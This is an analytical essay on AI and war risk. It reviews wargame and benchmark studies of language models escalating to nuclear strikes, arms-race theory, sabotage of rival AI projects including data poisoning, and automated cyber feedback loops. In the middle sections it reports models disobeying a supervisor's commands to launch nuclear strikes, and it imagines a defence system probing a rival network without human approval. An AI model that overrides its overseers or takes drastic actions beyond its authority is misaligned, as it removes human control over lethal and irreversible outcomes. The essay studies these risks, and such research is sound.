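Payne's games gave the models good reasons to escalate. A player that chose a lower rung than its opponent lost territory, and the rules offered no reward for ending a crisis peacefully. The briefings also encouraged escalation. One warned that allies would defect if the leader backed down. Another said that the side that hesitated "faces total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action. Gemini had received this second briefing when it deliberately chose full nuclear war, so it was arguably following advice. But the briefing did not compel escalation. Claude received the same one, noted that the intelligence was only moderately reliable, and began by returning its forces to their starting positions.

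Payne anticipates the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models. He replies that all three had the same briefings but played very differently, and that each kept its style whichever country it led. This is a good reason to think the models have tendencies of their own. It does not show how much they would escalate under other rules, because the shared setup could have pushed all three toward escalation.

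*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a crisis over an old border dispute. League and Dawson, who both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, let the players set their own goals and had them describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red was given new tactical nuclear weapons to raise the stakes, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The game turned nuclear only when Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

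They suggest that escalation may come from the objectives in a game, not from the models' dispositions. They ran each version only a few times, though, and say that so few runs cannot settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, with no fixed goals at first and no menu of moves.

If they are right, this is less comforting than it sounds, because a real navy would set its system's goals. It would tell the system to hold the reef, or to keep the other side away from it. The system's hostility would then come from its instructions, but it would still choose how far to go in carrying them out.

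### Advice on a single decision

The largest test casts the model as an adviser. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, about half of them on escalation and the rest on acquiring nuclear weapons, stopping others from acquiring them, and arms control. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences to the text. They gave each prompt five times to eight models, four American and four Chinese, and collected about 380,000 answers.

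The researchers come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models and builds military planning tools. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) states that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Baidu's ERNIE recommended one of the two nuclear options least often, 8 per cent of the time, and Zhipu's GLM most often, 23 per cent of the time. Both companies are Chinese, so a model's home country is a poor guide to how cautious its recommendations are. Nearly all of the nuclear recommendations were for threats, and every model recommended using nuclear force less than 2 per cent of the time.

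Caution in one kind of decision did not carry over to others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis and never recommended nuclear use, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. GLM and Gemini declined about 70 per cent of the time. These refusals were partly due to the format, which offered only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate". With "none of the above" added to a sample of prompts, models chose it for 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The models in Payne's study had to choose from a menu without such an option.

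The answers were also unstable. When each escalation prompt was run five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of prompts, and at least four agreed for 67 per cent. For 11 per cent of these prompts, a model's five answers included both "no escalation" and a nuclear option. A commander at the reef who asked such a model the same question twice might be told first that the fleet should do nothing and then that the government should threaten a nuclear strike. More consistent models were not necessarily more cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis and also recommended nuclear use most often.

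### Whose crisis it is

The advice depended on which country was asking. In otherwise identical scenarios, the average nuclear-option rate across the models was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a sample of answers advising China, a quarter mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A good adviser would take such policies into account.

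The rates also do not divide by bloc. France's rate was close to Russia's, and China's was just below the United Kingdom's. In an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, which Elbaum and Panter summarise, models acted most aggressively when they played the United States or Britain. That benchmark used older models and covered foreign policy more broadly, so both results may be right, but together they make it hard to say that models simply portray one side as the aggressor.

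A model's decision can depend even more on who the enemy is than on which country is asking. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) ran a small test in November 2026 that included Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model leads a fictional country, and an enemy is about to kill 1,000 of that country's civilians. The model can prevent this only by destroying a missile battery in a crowded district, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. The table shows how often Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike.

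| Nationality of the enemy civilians | Strikes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| American | 0 |
| Israeli | 3 |
| French | 13 |
| Fictional country | 21 |
| Russian | 26 |
| Chinese | 27 |
| Iranian | 27 |

The pattern also held when the model led a real country. It struck China in 10 of 12 runs as the United States, but never struck the United States in 12 runs as China, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

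This is a clear case of antagonism by disposition, because nobody told the model to value Americans more. But the bias did not favor the side the model served. When playing the leader of China, it let 1,000 Chinese civilians die to spare the same number of Americans. The bias would restrain a Chinese commander who relied on the model, but the model would be much more willing to strike if an American commander relied on it.

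The result may not hold for other models. Fitoussi found a weaker version of the pattern in Claude Haiku 5.5 and none in Claude Opus 5.5, although the same company makes both of them and the model that showed the stronger pattern. The other models he tested (GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi) struck most of the time, regardless of who the victims were.

Where a war takes place seems to matter less. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) set the same air conflict between six anonymous countries in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and ran it 30 times with each of three models. The region made no detectable difference to how often the models attacked purely civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Two of the models attacked more dual-use targets, such as railway stations and power plants, when the war was outside the South China Sea.

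The choice of model made a larger difference. Llama 3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. These attacks were a small share of all decisions, as even Llama averaged only 3.5 civilian strikes per run, out of about 250 possible actions. But a small chance of an unlawful order adds up over a long conflict. The attacks also became more severe, with expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rising from an average of about 17 in the first four turns to 28 in the last five. Drinkall based these estimates on a handful of past attacks, so they are better for comparing strikes than for predicting casualties.

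### How much the prompt can change

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, designed a game to make a nuclear launch as tempting as possible. Two countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so Beta cannot retaliate, and a launch wins the game immediately. The model acts as Alpha's adviser and makes one decision, in the final round. The prompt includes the leaders' expectation that the model will win and does not mention civilians.

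Touchent wrote three versions of the scenario, in which Alpha was losing, level or already winning, and translated them into other languages. The table covers some of the models and gives the percentage of runs in which each one launched, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
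| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 / 93 | 100 / 87 | 100 / 97 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 / 93 | 83 / 93 | 100 / 87 |

GPT-5.2, Qwen and DeepSeek nearly always launched, even when they were already winning and had no need to. The Claude models and Gemini Pro hesitated in some versions, and in those versions using Japanese made them more restrained.

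The language a model reasons in appears to matter more than the language of the prompt. When the prompt was in English and Alpha was winning, Claude Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time if it had to reason in English and 37 per cent if it had to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which has many words for the effects of the atomic bombs, steers the model's reasoning toward victims. When Sonnet's English reasoning used moral vocabulary, it launched in 1 of 13 runs, compared with 11 of 17 without such words. This correlation doesn't show that the words caused the restraint.

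Switching from English to another language did not always reduce launches. In the level version, Claude Opus never launched in English but launched 30 per cent of the time in Portuguese. A Claude model did the translations, which may have influenced the results. Touchent did not test Mandarin, so the results do not show how a model might advise the Chinese navy in its own language.

Users can also reduce escalation by changing a model's settings or instructions. Elbaum and Panter tested this by rerunning a version of Rivera's game with a small model from Mistral. They first changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Reducing it from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. A short instruction to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. A 50-word summary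 of research on escalation cut it by only about 8 per cent.

The paper concludes that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Ten runs per setting with one small model are too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since the countries still escalated over the 14 days. The method also depends on the system's owner wanting restraint, since a government that can make its system less aggressive with a few dozen words can probably make it more aggressive just as easily.

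### One model in three tests

GPT-5.2 was tested in Payne's games, the benchmark and Touchent's test, so comparing its results helps show how the set-up affects escalation. It recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation in the benchmark, but launched in all of Touchent's English runs. In Payne's games, it reached the rung for tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one.

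Some of the gap arises because one test counts answers and another counts whole games, which give a player many chances to use a nuclear weapon. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of using one on each turn, it would have roughly a 20 per cent chance of doing so at some point in 22 turns, about the average length of Payne's open-ended games. GPT-5.2's one in six is in line with that. Games with deadlines lasted 11 turns on average, which would make the chance about 10 per cent. GPT-5.2's eight out of eight in those games is far more than a 1 per cent chance per turn would explain, even if a few of those were threats instead of strikes.

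GPT-5.2's play is consistent with its advice in the benchmark only when the game has no deadline. Alarming language alone probably does not explain the change, because GPT-5.2's nuclear-option rate rose by only about 4 percentage points when Jensen and colleagues told models that a state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike. Payne's deadline games and Touchent's test both have a final turn, a clear definition of winning, and no consequences afterwards. Real crises have deadlines too, but a government that used nuclear weapons to win one would have to face the consequences.

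### Where the aggression comes from

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) think the training text is a likely source of escalation. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them. They express their doubts in private meetings, which do not end up in training data. A model that learned from the public record would therefore get a distorted idea of how leaders think.

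Some of the evidence fits this explanation. GPT-4-Base, which was trained on text but not on human feedback, escalated most in Rivera's game. The effect of Japanese is consistent with models learning different attitudes from different bodies of writing. League and Dawson report that France invaded Russia in 1812 in every one of their Napoleonic wargames, whatever the situation on the map. A model that repeats history in this way may also repeat ideas from the strategic literature.

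But the training text cannot be the only cause. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, yet in the English version of Touchent's test with evenly matched sides, Claude Opus never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. Differences in post-training are a plausible reason. Payne suggests that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that a deadline could overcome this reluctance, though he cannot prove it from outside the company. Even at its most aggressive, GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets.

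These explanations are compatible. A model could learn the logic of nuclear threats from its training text, become more or less willing to act on it in post-training, and then act on it when its instructions make winning the only goal. On present evidence, the situation and the instructions seem to have the largest effect, because changing them can move the same model from almost never using nuclear weapons to almost always using them.

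League and Dawson propose a direct test that would keep one model and one scenario fixed, then vary whether the game sets the players' objectives and whether players choose moves from a menu or describe them freely. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. If escalation mostly disappeared without a set objective, the earlier results would be due more to the design of the games than to the models.

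### From a game to a crisis

Another objection, from Panda and Reddie, is that treating these games as wargames is a category error, because a wargame studies how people think under pressure. They argue that games between models provide data about models, but very little about how human leaders would handle a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson reply that future decisions will probably come from people working with AI, so the AI's part in them is a proper subject for wargames. The objection is strong against using the results to predict a war between today's governments. It matters less when asking what rival AI systems would do, since that is a question about models.

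None of these experiments tested whether a commander would follow the model's advice. Payne's games show what might happen if states delegated the whole crisis to models, and the benchmark shows what an adviser might suggest, but neither shows what a navy would do. Jensen and colleagues want further research on this question, along with human answers to the same scenarios. Human players would be an imperfect standard, since League and Dawson note that wargames make people more inclined to act than they would be in reality.

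Keeping a person in charge helps only if the system obeys. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, goes further than most critics and would keep such games out of military planning unless someone has produced an auditable argument that they are safe to use. One danger Matlin lists is that a model acting as umpire, as one did in Rivera's game, can itself escalate a conflict through the way it describes events. Matlin would use open-ended wargames to look for failures in the models people plan to rely on.

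The large experiments used models that are now out of date. Payne's were from 2025, and newer versions have since replaced those in the benchmark and Touchent's test. Fitoussi's test includes more recent models, but it is far smaller and comes from one person's blog. Newer models could be more restrained, or simply better at winning. The differences between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 suggest that a result for one model may not hold even for another from the same company and generation. A navy would therefore need to test the exact version it planned to use, with the orders it planned to give, and repeat the tests whenever either changed. Even then, it would have to guess how the rival's system would respond.

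## Is the AI rivalry an arms race, and do arms races lead to war?

The military part of the AI rivalry resembles an arms race, but the much larger commercial part mostly does not. Arms races have often come before wars, though researchers disagree about how often, and about whether the weapons cause the wars or the same disputes cause both. Of the four claims in the chain, a race matters most to the second, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to hand decisions to machines before testing them properly.

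### The security dilemma

Two navies that each buy better AI because the other has done so face the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but a state can rarely protect itself without threatening others. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could also seize German trade and colonies.

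Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo favoured this because Britain would be much worse off if Russia alone built one, though if both countries did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no safer. The memo left out the possibility that neither would build.

The dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when nobody can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. Jervis described four possible worlds, depending on which of these conditions hold.

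| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous; close to how leaders saw Europe before 1914 | Some danger, but both sides can be fairly safe; most of history |
| Attack and defence look different | No dilemma, but aggression can pay, and preparing for it gives warning | Doubly stable |

His example of the safest world is one in which both superpowers keep their nuclear missiles on submarines that nobody can find. These missiles can destroy cities in retaliation but are little use against other submarines, so each side can build more without endangering the other's missiles.

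Very little AI works like that. A program that finds weaknesses in a navy's own network can also find them in a rival's. From outside, a data centre that trains a customer service model looks much like one that trains a model for planning wars. AI therefore belongs in the top row of the table, but it is unclear which column it belongs in.

Some analysts fear that AI will favour attackers, for instance by locating the submarines and mobile launchers on which nuclear deterrence depends. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts. The war in Ukraine arguably suggests an advantage for defenders, since cheap drones and dense sensor networks mean that massed armoured attacks now bring ruinous losses, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). The balance between attack and defence may also differ between land warfare and computer networks.

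Governments' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can matter as much as the actual balance. Before 1914, Europe's leaders expected quick victories because Bismarck's wars had been quick. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks Europe could have been in the safest of his four worlds if its leaders had understood the weapons they already owned. No two great powers have yet fought each other with modern AI, so today's leaders also have to guess whether it favors attackers or defenders.

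### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, described how two sides' arms programmes could feed each other. If *x* and *y* are the two sides' levels of arms, then

d*x*/d*t* = *ay* − *mx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *bx* − *ny* + *h*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the arms levels change. *a* and *b* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, while *m* and *n* measure how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The grievances *g* and *h* would make each side arm even if the other had no arms.

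The race settles if restraint outweighs reaction, that is, if *mn* is greater than *ab*. Suppose the restraint terms *m* and *n* and the grievance terms *g* and *h* are all 1, and the reaction terms *a* and *b* are both 0.5. Each side's arms then settle at a level of 2, where the rival's arms and the grievance push the level up by 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 and cost pulls it down by 2. If *a* and *b* are 0.9, each side settles at 10. If they are 1.2, the race never settles, and each side, starting from zero, reaches about 9 after five units of time and about 32 after ten.

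Grievances can also be negative, representing goodwill. With *a* and *b* still at 1.2 and both grievances at −1, two equally armed sides disarm if they start below 5 and race without limit if they start above it. Richardson believed that Europe had passed such a threshold. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) reproduces a passage in which he calculated that goodwill between the two opposing alliances would have offset £194 million of yearly defence spending by their four main members, which spent £199 million in 1909.

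Jervis agrees that the theory fits these years well. But Richardson drew his line through only four yearly changes in spending, and later attempts to fit the equations to other rivalries have been much less successful. Between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s, for example, the American nuclear stockpile shrank while the Soviet one kept growing.

Richardson's equations describe how levels of arms rise or fall, but they do not include war. They assume that the two governments cannot look ahead, negotiate, make alliances or run out of money. Richardson himself thought he was describing what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations also require each side's strength to be a single number, which is hard to produce for battleships and harder for AI.

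The model therefore describes some machines better than it describes most governments. The two navies' network defences, for example, would react to each other by a fixed rule, and a probe requires so few resources that almost nothing would restrain them.

### Two famous races

Germany began to build a large battle fleet in 1898, and Britain responded with more and better battleships. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, but that no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis points out that Grey overlooked the damage the British fleet could do to German trade.

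By 1912 Germany was moving money back to its army, and Britain had more or less won the naval race. War came two years later, out of a crisis in the Balkans. Both navies began it on the defensive, because mines, submarines and coastal fortifications made attacking the enemy's ports hopeless. On land, each side hurried because it believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. The naval race did not set off the fighting, though it had helped make enemies of Britain and Germany, which Jervis considers natural allies in many respects.

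The nuclear arms race did not end in war between the superpowers, though the American stockpile reached about 31,000 warheads in the 1960s and the Soviet one about 40,000 in the 1980s. Luck may have been one reason. Another is that both sides eventually had weapons that could survive a first strike, so neither would have gained by attacking first.

The Cold War may not have been a security dilemma. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls being surprised to realise that Jervis himself had concluded that the dilemma did not cause the Cold War. If two states want incompatible things, reassuring each other about their weapons will not end the quarrel. The same could be true of China and the United States over Taiwan, however well they understood each other's AI.

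### Counting races and wars

In a 1979 study, the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that occurred during an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

Critics objected that Wallace had counted each pair of opponents as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied many of his 26 wars. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined the disputes that were part of the same war and used a different measure of military build-up. He found that only a quarter of disputes with a mutual build-up led to war, and that 10 of his 13 wars were not preceded by a mutual build-up. Susan Sample's later work found a link between build-ups and war in disputes before 1945 but not afterwards, possibly because of nuclear weapons.

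Even a strong correlation would leave the cause uncertain. Governments buy weapons when they expect to fight, so the expectation could produce both the race and the war. A study that looks only at disputes also leaves out any case in which a build-up frightened a rival into avoiding one, which would make arms races look more dangerous than they are. But a race might also create disputes that would not otherwise have occurred, and such a study would miss that effect too.

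*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* concludes that arms races do not reliably cause war, and that the effect depends on the underlying rivalry, the balance between attack and defence, and whether the two sides are really responding to each other. That seems a fair reading, but it is little reassurance about the two navies at the reef because they already have a territorial dispute.

### How a race can make AI less safe

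An AI race could also do harm without a war. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

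A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by *se*, so the better chance of winning adds *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

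The formulas give the following chances of disaster, in per cent, when *μ* is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60 | 72 | 67 |

Less enmity makes every case in the table safer. Surprisingly, ignorance of a rival's progress also helps, because a leading team that knows a rival is close behind will take more risks to stay ahead. But in bargaining theory, hidden strength is a cause of war, so a government that revealed its progress in AI might make an attack less likely and a careless race more likely.

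Later work limits that result. According to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, information about rivals also lets some teams discover that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile. Making everyone's capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when a small lead is very likely to decide the winner, and is safer otherwise.

Theorists disagree about whether a big enough danger would stop the race. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it would not. A disaster hurts both sides whoever causes it, so it doesn't affect each side's choice between going first and going second, which is driven only by the fear of coming second. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever when the risk is low and cannot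 keep racing when it is high. The disagreement depends partly on whether a player believes that its own restraint would change what the other does, because holding back gains very little if the rival is certain to go ahead.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, more profitable but unsafe alternative. The researchers varied the maximum risk from unsafe development between 10 and 90 per cent. They concluded that the opponent's behaviour, early habits and fear of falling behind all encouraged unsafe choices, as well as a taste for risk. However, the risk in this game fell on the player who took it. A government whose mistake would also harm everyone else might be more careless, or more closely watched.

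Whether states can escape such a race depends on what they most want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that this describes AI, arguing that racing raises several risks, that its benefits are overestimated, and that it makes the rival more likely to race. If these drawbacks are large enough, the situation becomes what Jervis calls a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each prefers that to chasing a rabbit, but a hunter who doubts the other will chase the rabbit. Each state would then hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, or could verify this through inspections.

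### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect fear to restrain rival states instead. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain a monopoly on AI far beyond human ability or lose control of such a system. Knowing this, no state would openly bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe it already exists.

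Their ladder of sabotage begins with spying on developers' phones and messages. It moves on to covert damage, such as corrupting a model's training data, and then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling. Missile strikes and wider hostilities are the last resorts. They think the attacker has the easier task. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still reach it.

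They would keep the threat stable by making each step of the ladder clear in advance, putting large data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They would also have states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each remained vulnerable.

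The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in an important respect. Nuclear states threaten to retaliate after an attack that nobody could overlook, whereas a state would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before the danger arrives, based on a guess about what a training run will produce. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that stability would require both sides to see each other's projects well enough and to be able to disrupt them. The precedents it cites include the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. Neither case involved two sides deterring each other, and sabotage between two nuclear superpowers would be different.

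Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But no one will take damage that looks like a bug as a warning to stop. And once both governments expect hidden sabotage, each may blame the other when its own software fails.

Sabotage looks like an unreliable way to stop a race, and it may not work for long. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and they expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. There would then be no single data centre to threaten. The strongest argument for the proposal is that governments might try sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so agreeing on limits beforehand could still help.

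### Is "arms race" the right name?

Most scholars reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). They accept that the wider competition could include an arms race in military AI. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, is more sceptical, even about military AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* summarises his case that military spending on AI falls far short of the abnormal growth that marks a real arms race, and that the rivalry looks more like an ordinary security dilemma.

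The Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The request grew by about 31 per cent a year, but in 2024 it was only around 0.2 per cent of the whole defence request. These figures are old, and AI spending within larger weapons programmes is hard to count.

Private spending is much larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba plans to spend slightly more than $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Most of this money is meant to earn a profit, so counting it all as military spending would be odd. But the armed forces can use what it builds, and a rival's planners cannot tell how much of it they will use.

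Leaders often talk as if they were in a race. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) cites two examples: President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan, in which AI is central, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports that Victor Gao, of a Chinese think tank, said in September 2026 that China would never allow any country to dominate AI, though he was not speaking as a government official.

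The Chinese plan's language is competitive, but it does not show that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. Brookings finds Chinese policymakers more interested in making models efficient and getting people to use them. Rendall and colleagues also see no public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear race. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI risks.

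American export controls on chips are better evidence of a race than speeches are, because they cost American companies sales. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The US government describes the controls as a defence against Chinese military AI. The Chinese government can reasonably see them as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy, since hospitals use the same chips as weapons laboratories. In Richardson's terms, a measure meant to reduce *y*, China's arms, may also increase *h*, the grievance that makes China build more of them.

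Washington has alternately tightened and loosened these controls. Rendall and colleagues argue that a government fully committed to a race would not have let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China, as Washington did under certain conditions. It is hard to imagine the United States selling enriched uranium to Moscow in 1950. Continued trade makes this an unusual arms race but does not rule one out, since Britain and Germany traded heavily until 1914.

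Some of the people who warn most insistently of a race profit from it. Transformer describes how Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell to the Pentagon, used the Chinese threat to argue for a larger military AI budget. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI and later a co-author of the sabotage proposal, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that arms-race language is also used to resist regulation, mainly in the United States but also in China.

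Americans' belief that China is already racing for AI can still come true. Jervis argued that a lead in nuclear missiles brought political advantage mostly when both sides acted as if it did, and that the weaker side could remove much of that advantage by convincingly treating the lead as meaningless. A president who says that the winner of AI wins everything treats the lead as decisive. He tells Beijing that second place is intolerable, and China may start racing in response.

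## How could machines carry two states into a war that neither chose?

The most plausible route is a feedback loop, in which one side's automatic response triggers the other's before anyone can check what started it. No known war has begun this way. The nearest examples are the 2010 stock market crash, in which trading programs reacted to each other at full speed, and the false missile warnings of the Cold War, which machines generated but people had a few minutes to question.

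### How a stray signal grows

The loop starts with a false or ambiguous signal. At the reef, the signal came when one navy's defence program strayed into the other's network, but a third party could also fake such an intrusion to set the two against each other. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys treats false alarms and deliberate spoofing as separate problems. Better sensors would reduce false alarms, but a skilled forger can study those sensors to learn how to fool them.

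The defence system that receives the signal sends a probe back along the same route without human approval. The other navy's system has no record of provoking the probe, so it labels it an attack and responds in kind. The two systems then keep responding to each other, and by the time the first officer opens an alert, they have exchanged several more responses since the event it describes.

Suppose each reply is 1.2 times as strong as the action it answers, and one comes every second. After twenty seconds, the twentieth reply is about 38 times as strong as the original signal (1.2 to the power of 20). If an officer had to approve each reply and took five minutes to do so, the twentieth would come after an hour and forty minutes, which would give the two governments time to talk.

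The outcome depends on whether the multiplier is above or below 1. At 0.8, the twentieth reply would be about 1 per cent as strong as the original signal. If the two systems have different multipliers, their product determines the outcome. If one responds at 1.2 and the other at 0.8, the product is 0.96, so the exchange weakens slightly with each round trip and slowly fades. (The same condition, in another form, determines whether an arms race settles in Richardson's equations.) One restrained side can therefore stop the loop if its multiplier is low enough to bring the product below 1. But neither navy knows the other's multiplier, so neither can work out the product in advance.

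A loop between network defences could lead to war if it affects people or machines that control weapons. If it disables one navy's radar, for example, the navy's commander might reasonably conclude that an attack is imminent.

### Sensible rules that fail together

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell more than 5 per cent and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) reconstructed the event from records of every trade in the E-mini, a contract that tracks an index of 500 large American companies.

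At 2.32 p.m. New York time, a large fund started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the trading volume over the previous minute, which is normally a reasonable way to avoid flooding a market. The same fund had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mixture of hand trading and programs that also took account of price and time.

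Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and try to hold very little at any moment. That rule is also sensible, since it limits their losses, but it meant they soon sold what they had bought, often to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official figures for the worst 14 seconds, when these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. These trades added to the trading volume, and the fund's program was set to sell faster as volume rose.

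Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. They concluded that these traders made the crash worse but did not trigger it, and that they had behaved in much the same way on the three calmer days before. An engineer who tested one of the traders' programs on any of those three days would have found nothing wrong with it.

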